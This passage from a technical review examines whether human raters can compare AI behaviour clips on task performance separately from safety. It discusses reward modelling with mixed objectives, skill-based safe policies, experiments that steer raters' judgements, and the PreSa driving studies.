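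Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling comparisons made under different instructions. They used a public dataset of chatbot comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and they trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

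Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the combined data. Researchers can use a low figure to detect that a dataset mixes objectives, even if they don't know which rater used which. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. Its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

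*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous comparisons determine only the overall share of raters who prefer one item to another. A split could come from lasting differences between people or from raters who had no preference but had to choose. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater isn't enough to recover the mix of rater types, but two are enough under mild conditions.

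With many comparisons per person, disagreement about safety becomes useful. Suppose two raters share the same task rewards and the same β, but one has λ = 0 and the other λ = 1. Separate reward models score Fast, Medium and Slow at 10, 9 and 7 for the first rater and 6, 7 and 7 for the second. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the safety costs, 4, 2 and 0. The task rewards remain ambiguous, as they do with a single rater. Resolving that ambiguity would take at least one rater whose safety weight is known, such as someone who reliably judges only the task.

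### Different goals with a shared safety standard

Lin and Brown study the case in which raters want different things but agree about what is unsafe. They write the reward of rater z at each step as

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

The personal part, r_user, reflects the rater's goal. The shared part, r_share, is −K if the action is unsafe in that state and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes either part separately.

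Their first theorem compares any safe trajectory with any unsafe one. If K exceeds 2LM, the bound behind the veto described earlier (L steps, with personal rewards between −M and M), every rater prefers the safe trajectory, whatever their goal. For any third trajectory, at least as many raters prefer the safe one to it as prefer the unsafe one to it. Since every rater also prefers the safe trajectory in a direct comparison with the unsafe one, its Borda count is higher. By the Borda result, a reward model fitted to unlimited data therefore scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

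This guarantee requires a reward model that can give each trajectory any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) explains how a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may rank a pair wrongly even when everyone agrees on it. A neural network is more flexible, but it also has to score many clips with the same parameters.

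The second theorem of Lin and Brown concerns a group that supplies most of the comparisons. Let n be the number of trajectories. For each pair on which raters disagree, count the trajectories that the dominant group ranks strictly between the two, and let N be the smallest such count. If the group's share of the data exceeds

(n − 1) / (N + n)

the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as the group does. To see why, compare how the two trajectories in a disputed pair fare against the whole collection. Each rater in the dominant group gives their favourite a lead of at least N + 1 wins, while any other rater can give the opposite one a lead of at most n − 1. Above the threshold, the group's lead prevails for every disputed pair.

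N is always zero, because raters who agreed with the group about every pair of neighbours in its ranking would agree with it about the entire ranking. This makes the threshold higher than it looks. The group needs a share above 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three trajectories and 99.9% for a thousand. In the second row of the table, for example, the raters who ignore safety need more than two-thirds of the data to put Fast first. A tighter bound in the appendix lowers the threshold to one-half when two groups have exactly opposite rankings, as in the first row.

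The dominance of the majority's goal matters when a designer reuses the learned reward. Suppose a new task has a programmed reward that ignores safety, and the designer adds the learned reward to discourage danger. The learned reward also contains the majority's goal, which pulls the agent away from the new task.

### Learning skills instead of one reward

Lin and Brown's remedy combines behaviours instead of rewards. It starts with sets of 16 comparisons, with each set coming from one rater, who can remain anonymous. A neural network called an encoder turns each set into a code of four numbers that summarises what the rater seems to want. A reward model receives the code along with each clip and learns to predict the rater's choices. Training also keeps the codes close to a fixed probability distribution so that they don't spread out arbitrarily.

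A policy then receives the code as an extra input and learns from recorded trajectories to maximise the corresponding reward. Each code produces a different skill, such as heading for one corner of a map while avoiding hazards. In a second version of the method, the policy learns its skills directly from the comparisons.

For a new task, the designer supplies a reward that ignores safety. A high-level policy learns which code to choose at each step to earn the most reward, and the fixed skill policy turns that code into an action. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, so does any combination of them. A penalty discourages the high-level policy from choosing codes unlike those in the original data, because unfamiliar codes could produce unpredictable behaviour.

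Because real skills are imperfect, Lin and Brown bound the expected number of violations. This number is at most the number of skill segments in a trajectory, times the largest shortfall of any skill from its best achievable score, divided by K. With K = 10 and a shortfall of 2, each segment adds at most 0.2 expected violations.

### Results in simulation

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated environments. In Reach, Run and Circle, a ball has to reach a target, or run or circle at a set speed, without entering forbidden areas. In the other three, robots called Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah have to move in a set direction without exceeding a speed limit. The simulated raters had two or four different goals, depending on the environment. A computer generated their choices from known rewards, with a penalty of 10 for each unsafe step. Most of the new tasks had targets, speeds or directions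 that no rater had been given.

This penalty is smaller than the first theorem requires. Clips lasted 16 steps in Reach and 64 in Run, with personal rewards of up to 1 per step, so the theorem's bounds are 32 and 128. Lin and Brown found that larger penalties made it harder for agents to explore. Even with the smaller penalty, safe samples scored higher than unsafe ones in the two environments where they plotted the learned rewards.

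The table gives averages over the six environments. A task reward of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to a method that knows the true safety reward. A safety cost of 1 corresponds to training on the task reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety reward known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
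| Task reward and a reward learned from mixed comparisons, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills avoided nearly all the unsafe behaviour at a moderate loss of task reward, but they weren't better than the equally weighted sum everywhere. In Circle, the weighted sum earned 1.09 without any cost, while the two skill methods earned 0.90 and 0.91. In Reach, the skills learned through a reward model had a cost of 0.166, compared with 0.101 for the weighted sum. Much of the skill methods' higher average comes from HalfCheetah, where they earned 0.96 and 0.92 and the weighted sum earned 0.44.

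In another test, one goal had ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over ten different weights on the learned reward, the weighted sum's task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. For skills learned through a reward model, the task reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 and the cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. The average understates how well the weighted sum can do with a good weight, but picking one requires a way to measure safety, which the designer in this scenario doesn't have. With a weight of 0.9 on the learned reward, agents stayed safe but did well only on tasks that matched the majority's goal.

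A small language experiment had similar results. Two simulated users supplied 80% and 20% of the comparisons between answers about pets. They ranked cats, dogs and birds differently, but both rejected harmful answers. On new rankings, training on the task reward alone produced a reward of 0.95 and harmful answers 24% of the time. The skill-based method produced a reward of 0.75 and no harmful answers.

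### Can the mixture replace the instruction?

Lin and Brown argue that it is realistic to assume an unknown mixture of objectives. If raters' goals vary but their safety standard is the same, whatever they all agree on is evidence about safety, and they don't need to be told to ignore anything.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to expert demonstrations in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. A kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A rule learned from demonstrations of a single task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, and adding demonstrations of other tasks narrows what it forbids.

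The argument works only if goals vary more than safety standards do. If everyone in a driving study wants to cross the junction quickly, raters share the task as much as they share safety standards, so their agreement can't be used to separate the two. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the split into personal and shared parts isn't unique. Their method also learns only the safety part, and the designer has to program the reward for the new task. It therefore offers little help with tasks like cleaning a table, for which nobody can write that reward.

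Their own results favour asking about safety separately when that is possible, since safety-only comparisons led to more task reward and no more safety cost than either skill method. But the simulated raters who made those comparisons ignored their goals completely. Real people might let their goals influence their safety judgements, and the simulations don't show how much influence would cancel the advantage.

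Differences in safety standards weaken the method further. Lin and Brown consider raters who agree about costs but tolerate different amounts, and conclude that the only standard all the raters share is the most permissive one. In the two-group example, 60% of raters tolerate any cost, so the raters share no limit for the method to learn. A policy can also exceed a cost budget by switching between skills that each stay within it. For example, if one skill incurs a cost of 1 on its first step and another incurs a cost of 1 on its second step, each stays within a budget of 1, but a policy that switches between them can incur a cost of 2. Keeping each skill active for longer reduces the problem but makes the agent less flexible.

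Errors in the data also harm safety more than task reward. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some of the simulated choices, safety costs rose while task reward barely changed. Using fewer comparisons per rater had a similar effect, because the encoder was more likely to treat the less dangerous of two unsafe clips as something the rater wanted.

Whether real raters share a safety standard probably depends on the subject. Most people would presumably agree that hitting a pedestrian is unsafe but disagree about how closely one car may follow another. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) builds each user's risk preference into the safety constraint, because drivers perceive risk differently. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave images higher harm scores than men did, on average. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural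 Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture matters even in safety datasets that weren't designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, investigated why such disagreements occur. They analysed safety labels from 123 people who had each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels. Some disagreements came from unclear guidelines. For example, raters differed over whether changing the subject is a safe response to a harmful message. Raters also differed by age group and level of education.

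Other raters were supposed to label only the chatbot's response, but they misunderstood and labelled conversations unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Lin and Brown's simulated raters couldn't have made this mistake, because they never had to follow an instruction.

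## Experiments that change the question or train the rater

Researchers have given raters of clips written instructions since at least 2017, but they have seldom tested what the wording does to the answers.

### Instructions in practice

Christiano and colleagues printed their contractors' instructions in an appendix. Some of the task guides ranked the criteria by priority, as the Ant guide did with standing upright and speed. For Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, the first priority was that its centre move right, and moving left was worse than not moving. Height mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied on movement.

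This kind of ordering works like the veto described earlier, because no amount of speed makes up for a fall. It also helped the robot learn on the Ant task. Human comparisons outperformed simulated ones based on the programmed reward, apparently because contractors favoured upright robots. The programmed reward included a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

The Atari guides, like the one for BeamRider, graded events instead of ranking criteria. They didn't specify how to weigh events against each other, so contractors had to decide for themselves whether several good events outweighed one very bad one. The racing game Enduro had two guides, one with the goal of passing as many cars as possible and the other with the goal of staying level with them. An agent trained for the second goal stayed almost exactly level for much of the game, although the researchers supplied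 those comparisons themselves. A new instruction can thus turn overtaking from good to bad, but a task-only comparison requires the rater to keep the same goal and disregard a harm.

The researchers also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' programmed rewards, because people can't see force in a video. A cost that isn't visible in the video can't affect a rater's choice, whatever instructions the rater gets.

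Later projects vary in how fully they specify the criteria for raters. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people compared robot videos "based ONLY on these criteria". The criteria were smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, but not safety. All three agreed on about 80% of pairs, but this doesn't show that they ignored safety, since they may all have disliked the same dangerous movement. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) gave ten participants three criteria, one of which combined stability, safety and repeatability, so it is impossible to tell from their choices how much safety counted.

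Other projects ask for an overall verdict. Raters in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) said which robot performed better overall and wrote down why, and the researchers found that requiring a reason made the answers more accurate. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators gave each attempt a rough score for partial success and also said which robot they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, they either preferred one robot despite tied scores or preferred the robot with the lower score. Overall preferences therefore reflect something besides task completion, though not necessarily safety.

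Instructions can also give participants a known reward. In *CRED* (2026), researchers wanted to check the learned reward against a known one, so they told participants that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers suspect that a few outliers in another task came from participants who didn't follow the instructions. None of these projects compared different wordings, so they can't show how much difference an instruction makes.

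### Summed reward, regret and change in expected return

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025; revised journal version 2026) ran the most direct test of whether researchers can steer people who compare trajectories, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Learning algorithms are built on the assumption that people judge clips in a particular way, and the researchers wanted to make people's judgements fit that assumption without changing what people value. They weren't trying to separate task from safety.

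They considered three quantities that a rater might be judging. Let V(s) be the total reward a perfect driver could expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the total expected from taking action a in state s and then driving perfectly.

- Summed reward, which the paper calls partial return, is the reward earned within the clip: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ.
- Change in expected return adds the difference between the end and the start of the clip: r₁ + … + rₖ + V(end) − V(start).
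- Regret adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available: the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps of the clip. A perfect clip has a regret of 0.

Any of them can replace the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret. If the environment is deterministic, Q(s, a) is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. The intermediate values then cancel, and regret equals the change in expected return with the sign reversed.

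The paper illustrates the difference with a vehicle that loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One path earns more points within the clip, and the other follows the better route. An example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so a perfect driver would finish with 50 − 6 = 44 points. In one clip it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends seven moves from the goal. In the other it drives three moves straight towards the goal.

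| Clip | Summed reward | Value of final position | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | −1 | 43 | −2 | 2 |
| Direct | −3 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

Two raters can both want the vehicle to get as many points as possible and still choose differently. If both follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the one who uses summed reward picks the coins 88% of the time, while the one who uses regret picks the direct route 88% of the time.

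Regret and change in expected return can rank clips differently when outcomes are random. In the paper's second example, the vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which loses 50 points and ends the trip. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so V(start) is 40, and the tunnel leads with equal probability to a spot one move from the goal or to the sheep. Entering takes one move, so its expected total is −1 + ½(49) + ½(−50) = −1.5, and its regret is 41.5. If the vehicle is lucky, though, its change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 40 = 8, compared with 0 for driving one move towards the goal. The lucky gamble is therefore the better clip by change in expected return but much the worse by regret. Both clips have a summed reward of −1.

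The same distinction applies to dangerous driving that happens to end well. If a driver overtakes recklessly but does not collide with anything, a simulator may record no harm, and a rater who judges only the events in the clip has no reason to object.

### How the experiments worked

Participants first learned the rules of a small delivery game by playing it. The vehicle moves on a grid, and each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 point, roadblocks subtract 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of short clips, usually of three moves each. In every experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a control group or a group steered towards one of the statistics.

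They tested whether the steered group's choices fitted the target statistic better than the control group's did, using the average log-loss of the predicted choices and the share of choices that matched the clip favoured by the statistic. They also tested whether the choices produced a better reward function. To do this, they fitted a reward function using the target statistic, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy by the true rules. They counted a policy as near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from that of random driving to that of perfect driving.

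The table shows the share of choices that matched the target, first for the control group and then for the steered group.

| What the researchers changed | Target | People (steered / control) | Choices matching target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the statistic | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
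| Trained raters, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Trained raters, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Trained raters, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Trained raters, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
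| Question only, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

### Displaying the statistic

In the first experiment, everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs. One group saw each clip's summed reward, another saw its regret, and the control group saw only the clips. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but both groups' choices shifted strongly towards the number they saw. The learned rewards also improved, except that the summed-reward group did no better than the control group with the largest sets of comparisons.

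This method is impractical because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. It does show how much people's choices can change when they have all the information they need. But people don't always follow a displayed number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the total reward of each robot clip as a reference for ambiguous cases. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

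### Training raters

The second experiment taught people a rule before the main rating task. The summed-reward group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on 18 pairs. They judged the first six as they liked, then learned the rule, saw a worked example and judged six more with feedback on each answer. Finally, they learned which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path because it might score more later, and judged the last six with feedback. The regret group had equivalent training based on the "biggest possible final score", which is summed reward plus V(end). This score can stand in for regret because both clips in a pair started in the same place and the game involved no chance.

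Each person then judged 50 new pairs. The researchers also changed the question. They asked the trained groups which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while they asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" Both shifts were statistically significant, but the effect of training is mixed with the effect of a very explicit question.

Raters trained on the summed-reward rule didn't fully believe in it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while raters trained on the regret rule averaged 6.3 for theirs. Yet both groups followed their rule about equally often. This is encouraging for task-only comparisons, which may also require people to apply a standard they wouldn't choose themselves.

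But following the rule didn't guarantee a useful reward. Rewards fitted to the summed-reward group's choices led to near-optimal driving less often than rewards fitted to the control group's choices. The likely cause is that when two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step never changes which clip has the higher sum, but it can change the best policy. Adding 2 points per step would change the reward for an ordinary move from -1 to 1, and the best policy would then be to drive around forever.

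A pair in which one clip ends early can reveal the constant, since the shorter clip collects it fewer times. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had such a clip. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one vehicle reached its destination early, the summed-reward method produced near-optimal policies more often, including for the control group. So at least part of the problem was how the clips were selected. Training raters to judge only the task could run into the same problem, no matter how well they follow the instructions.

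### Taking the training to a new game

Designers who already have the right reward function don't need raters, so the third experiment trained participants in the delivery game and then had them rate clips from a different game. In the new game, a spaceship flies to Earth through asteroid fields and can collect gold nuggets. The point values differ from those in the delivery game, and participants learned them before rating.

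The summed-reward rule carried over well, with 86% of choices matching it, but the regret rule didn't carry over at all. The researchers attribute the failure to fatigue, since calculating regret requires working out the best possible continuation of each path. The regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated their ability to determine the statistic lower (4.6 against 6.0). They still agreed with their rule more than the summed-reward group agreed with its own.

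The control group also left less room for improvement, because 73% of its choices already matched regret. Untrained people apparently consider the future without calculating anything, and the researchers suggest teaching regret as an intuition rather than a calculation.

The regret group's choices produced a better learned reward than the control group's, even though they fitted regret no better overall. The researchers judged the improvement by comparing curves, without a significance test, so chance is a plausible explanation.

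### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment is closest to what most designers would do. Everyone had the same introduction to the delivery game, and only the question differed:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Summed reward: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers chose the wordings by proposing candidates and voting on them. One rejected candidate for summed reward would have had people consider "only exactly what happened during the path", which is closer to a direct instruction to ignore the future.

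The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with summed reward by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the gain from training. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. The rewards learned from both sets of choices were better than those learned from the control group's choices.

The fifth experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle without penalty to another tunnel, chosen at random. Entering one was worthwhile only when the vehicle was far from the destination. The control and regret questions stayed the same, and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to direct attention to change in expected return. Neither the regret question nor the new one moved choices significantly towards its target, but the new one did move them significantly towards regret. The reward learned with change in expected return still improved, while the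 reward learned with regret improved only with larger sets of comparisons.

A question that seems precise to a researcher can mean something else to a rater. Researchers who tell raters to "judge performance only" would have to test that wording on clips with known correct answers.

These findings come from few people. In the fourth experiment, each group of nine people made around 440 choices, and the statistical tests compared choices instead of people. One unusual rater can account for fifty of those choices, so the results are probably less certain than the significance levels suggest. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants, who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

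In the first, second and fourth experiments, each steered group fitted its own target best. This is evidence against another possible objection, that the interventions merely taught people the game's rewards better. If that were all they did, a steered group should have fitted both statistics better than the other groups did.

### What carries over to task and safety

The question about immediate outcomes is similar in form to a task-only instruction. Let ΔG be one clip's lead over the other in summed reward, and let ΔF be its lead in V(end) − V(start), the change in future prospects. A rater's choices can then follow

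log-odds = aΔG + bΔF

Someone who judges by regret in a game without chance has a = b, and someone who judges only by immediate outcomes has b = 0. Asking people to disregard the future is a request to set b to zero, just as asking them to disregard safety is a request to set λ to zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plotted the choices against these two quantities. After the change of question, future prospects still visibly influenced every group, including the one that was supposed to judge immediate outcomes. The influence was much smaller after training in summed reward, or with it on display. The researchers judged this by eye and didn't estimate b. Still, the pattern suggests that a single line of instruction leaves much of the unwanted influence in place, and that practice with feedback removes more of it.

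Researchers could easily train raters to judge the task alone in the same way. A simulator can record task reward and safety cost separately, so researchers could show people conflict pairs and tell them after each answer which clip had the higher task reward. The summed-reward rule succeeded in a new game, which gives some hope that people could learn a simple task-only rule in a simulator and apply it elsewhere. However, even a simple rule may be hard to follow when a clip shows someone getting hurt.

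The experiments provide no evidence on that point. Participants learned a single reward function that already penalized harm, with −50 for hitting a sheep alongside the road costs and coins. Every statistic in the study included that penalty, and no participant had to ignore it. Hitting a sheep also ended the trip, so it was a task failure as well as a harm.

The researchers discarded the data of anyone who preferred a clip that ended with hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This was a sensible attention check, because hitting a sheep was the worst possible outcome in the game. But a task-only comparison can require the same answer. If one car drives further but injures an animal, a rater who judges performance alone should choose it. An experiment on task and safety would have to keep the people this study excluded, and test whether the other raters could learn to answer as they did.

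People may also find it easier to disregard a future they haven't seen than a collision they have just watched. The reverse is also possible, because a collision is easier to identify.

### Directing attention to named qualities

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied instructions that direct a rater's attention towards a quality instead of away from it. Their robot arm first learns a task from a person's demonstrations and identifies which aspects the person demonstrated poorly. For example, when a person teaches it to carry a mug of coffee, it may learn to avoid a laptop but not how far to stay from people. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories with a note that names the uncertain aspects and adds, "Please focus on these features when comparing the two trajectories."

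The learning algorithm assumes that the person attends only to the features in the note. Its version of the Bradley–Terry formula has a separate factor for how much the person attends to each feature, and this factor is zero for every feature outside the note. A designer makes the same assumption when treating task-only comparisons as if λ were zero. The simulated raters satisfied this assumption by construction.

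The user study independently varied whether people saw the note and whether the robot's initial beliefs accounted for the gaps in the demonstrations. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The note evidently helps, but a better reward doesn't show that people ignored the other features. Those features also have little room to affect the choice when a pair differs mainly in the named feature, but much more in conflict pairs.

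Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) dropped the overall question in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Raters compared two complete robot trajectories separately on each of several named qualities, such as speed, safety or carefulness, and could also define their own. Given a trajectory and the name of a quality, a single reward model predicted the raters' choice on that quality. The policy then learned to act on a requested level of each quality. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this approach beat methods based on overall preferences or simple success labels by 38 percentage points.

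Some of their results suggest that people can rate one quality without being swayed by another. In one simulated task, the starting data showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly, and the goal was to put it on the right peg quickly. The policy could produce combinations of this kind that were missing from the data, which would be hard to explain if the ratings of speed had mostly reflected which peg the robot chose. But choosing a peg isn't dangerous, and Torne and colleagues didn't test whether raters judge speed differently when the faster robot nearly hits someone.

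### Changing what raters believe about the agent

Raters' choices can shift even when the question stays the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) had people compare simulated driving clips and told them the purpose was to improve a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and overtake a slower vehicle, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

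Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car on the same route for the same length of time, driving to save time in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. All the driving was legal. After excluding inattentive participants and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

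One short video changed how much caution people wanted from the same clips. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen competent driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The researchers explain this with a variant of regret. Ordinary regret assumes that the agent will drive perfectly after the clip ends, whereas their version assumes that it will drive the way the rater imagines. Overtaking is a good choice for a skilled driver but a bad one for a driver who may swerve. In a simulation, an agent had to avoid cliffs but took random steps half the time. Training with labels based on a flawless agent led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the correct error rate. The agent trained with the flawless-agent labels learned to walk close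 to the cliffs and often fell off.

This complicates measuring a safety weight. If a simulator counts only collisions and broken rules, both clips in each of these pairs have a safety cost of zero. The regression described earlier then can't attribute any of the choices to safety, so a preference for the slower car will look like indifference to the task.

A task-only instruction would therefore have to specify whether raters should disregard risks as well as harmful events. Even then, a rater who had seen the car crash could prefer the cautious clip for a legitimate task reason, because a crash would keep the car from reaching its destination. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative footage of what the current policy can do, so that their judgments at least reflect that policy's abilities.

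## Driving studies that collect task and safety judgements separately

Even if raters can't fully ignore safety when told to, separate questions could still produce better policies than one overall question. Gong and colleagues tested this with human judgements of driving clips, but they compared complete training methods, so it is hard to tell how much the separate questions contributed.

### How PreSa trains a policy

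PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment) learns from recorded clips, so training doesn't require driving on the road. Each data item contains two clips, a comparison of them on task performance alone, and a safety label for each clip.

Training begins with imitation. The policy learns to copy the actions in all the clips, safe and unsafe alike, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy. From then on, as described earlier, a clip's score compares the current policy with the reference:

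S(clip) = Σ γᵗ log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

The task-only comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry formula, with S multiplied by a constant as each clip's score. This version of the formula assumes that raters judge by regret and not by summed reward. The safety labels enter through a second formula, which compares a clip's score with the average score S̄ of all the clips:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(S(clip) − S̄)])

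Here β controls how sharply the probability rises with the score. PreSa then solves

minimise the average of −log P(rater's choice) subject to the average of P(rater's label) ≥ δ

In the simulated tasks, δ was usually 0.9 or 0.95. A multiplier on the constraint increases while the policy falls short of δ, much as the penalty does in ordinary constrained training. Gong and colleagues avoid separate reward and cost models because small errors in these models accumulate over a long drive.

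Suppose raters rank the three clips by task performance, with Fast first, Medium second and Slow last, and label only Fast unsafe. The comparisons make Fast's actions more likely, but the labels lower Fast's score below the average and raise the other two above it. A strict safety constraint rules out Fast, and the comparisons then favour Medium over Slow.

This constraint requires the policy's scores to agree with the labels on recorded clips. Unlike a cost budget, it doesn't directly limit the average cost of the policy's own driving, so the earlier result that a fine can absorb a residual safety weight doesn't automatically apply. Safety concern in the comparisons would push the policy in the same direction as the labels and probably lower the multiplier, but training isn't guaranteed to produce the same policy.

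Gong and colleagues prove that agreement with the labels on the training clips carries over to new clips from the same source, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. They take this as assurance that the policy will stay safe in use, but a car driven by the policy can get into situations that none of the recorded drivers faced, and the proof does not cover those.

### Two driving tasks with human raters

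The human study used two tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn, in highway-env, the driving simulator described earlier. To get varied driving, the researchers trained policies with several cost functions and saved copies at different stages of training. They then drew pairs of clips at random.

For each pair, a labeller gave a task-only comparison, two safety labels and an overall comparison. The researchers collected each kind of answer in a separate run and reshuffled the clips each time, so that a judgement about safety wouldn't immediately influence one about the task. The precaution is sensible, but it can't stop a crash in a clip from influencing the task comparison, because the labeller sees the crash whichever question they are answering.

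The researchers trained one policy with PreSa on the task-only comparisons and safety labels. They trained a second on the overall comparisons with Contrastive Preference Learning, which is essentially PreSa without the safety constraint. They trained a third with a version of Safe RLHF adapted from language models. This method learns separate reward and cost models, then uses them to train the policy with a constrained learning algorithm.

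Evaluators then watched drives by the trained policies in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives task completion relative to PreSa, which scores 1 by definition, and the share of drives that evaluators considered safe.

| Method | Intersection: task | Intersection: safe | U-turn: task | U-turn: safe | Average: task | Average: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
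| PreSa | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 | 85% |
| Overall comparisons | 0.95 | 80% | 0.87 | 73% | 0.91 | 77% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.92 | 70% | 0.82 | 55% | 0.87 | 63% |

PreSa came first on both measures in both tasks, and Gong and colleagues conclude that separate feedback is valuable. But the sample was small, with 10 drives per method across three training runs. If that means 30 drives per task, which fits all but one of the percentages, PreSa produced 51 safe drives out of 60 and the policy trained on overall comparisons produced 46. That gap of 8 percentage points could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points. The 22-point gap between PreSa and Safe RLHF is harder to attribute to chance, although drives by the same trained policy aren't fully independent.

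### What else could explain the advantage

PreSa also learned from three judgements per pair, while the policy trained on overall comparisons learned from one, and only PreSa had a safety constraint. Gong and colleagues attribute the safer driving to the added safety feedback.

The PreSa experiments did not include a control policy trained on overall comparisons with the same safety labels and constraint. If such a policy had matched PreSa, the labels would explain the result and the task-only instruction would have added nothing. This is a realistic possibility, because in ordinary constrained training the weight that overall comparisons give to safety can replace part of the penalty for violating the constraint.

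Safe RLHF was also designed for separate feedback, yet it did worse on both measures than the policy trained on a single overall question. In this study, the choice of learning algorithm apparently mattered at least as much as the choice of question. Safe RLHF normally uses comparisons of which clip was safer, but the human data included none, so its cost model presumably had to rely on the labels.

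Another difficulty is that people judged the outcomes. A crashed car doesn't reach its destination, so a safer policy will tend to complete more drives, and PreSa's two advantages may partly be one advantage counted twice. If evaluators also let a near miss lower their opinion of how well the car did the task, they would give PreSa extra credit for task completion because it drove more safely. The separate questions are meant to prevent this confusion, but the evaluation can't detect it. Travel times and collision counts from the simulator would have provided an independent check.

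Gong and colleagues don't report how many people labelled the clips, what instructions they received, or how often the task-only and overall choices differed. So they assume that the instruction worked without measuring whether it did.

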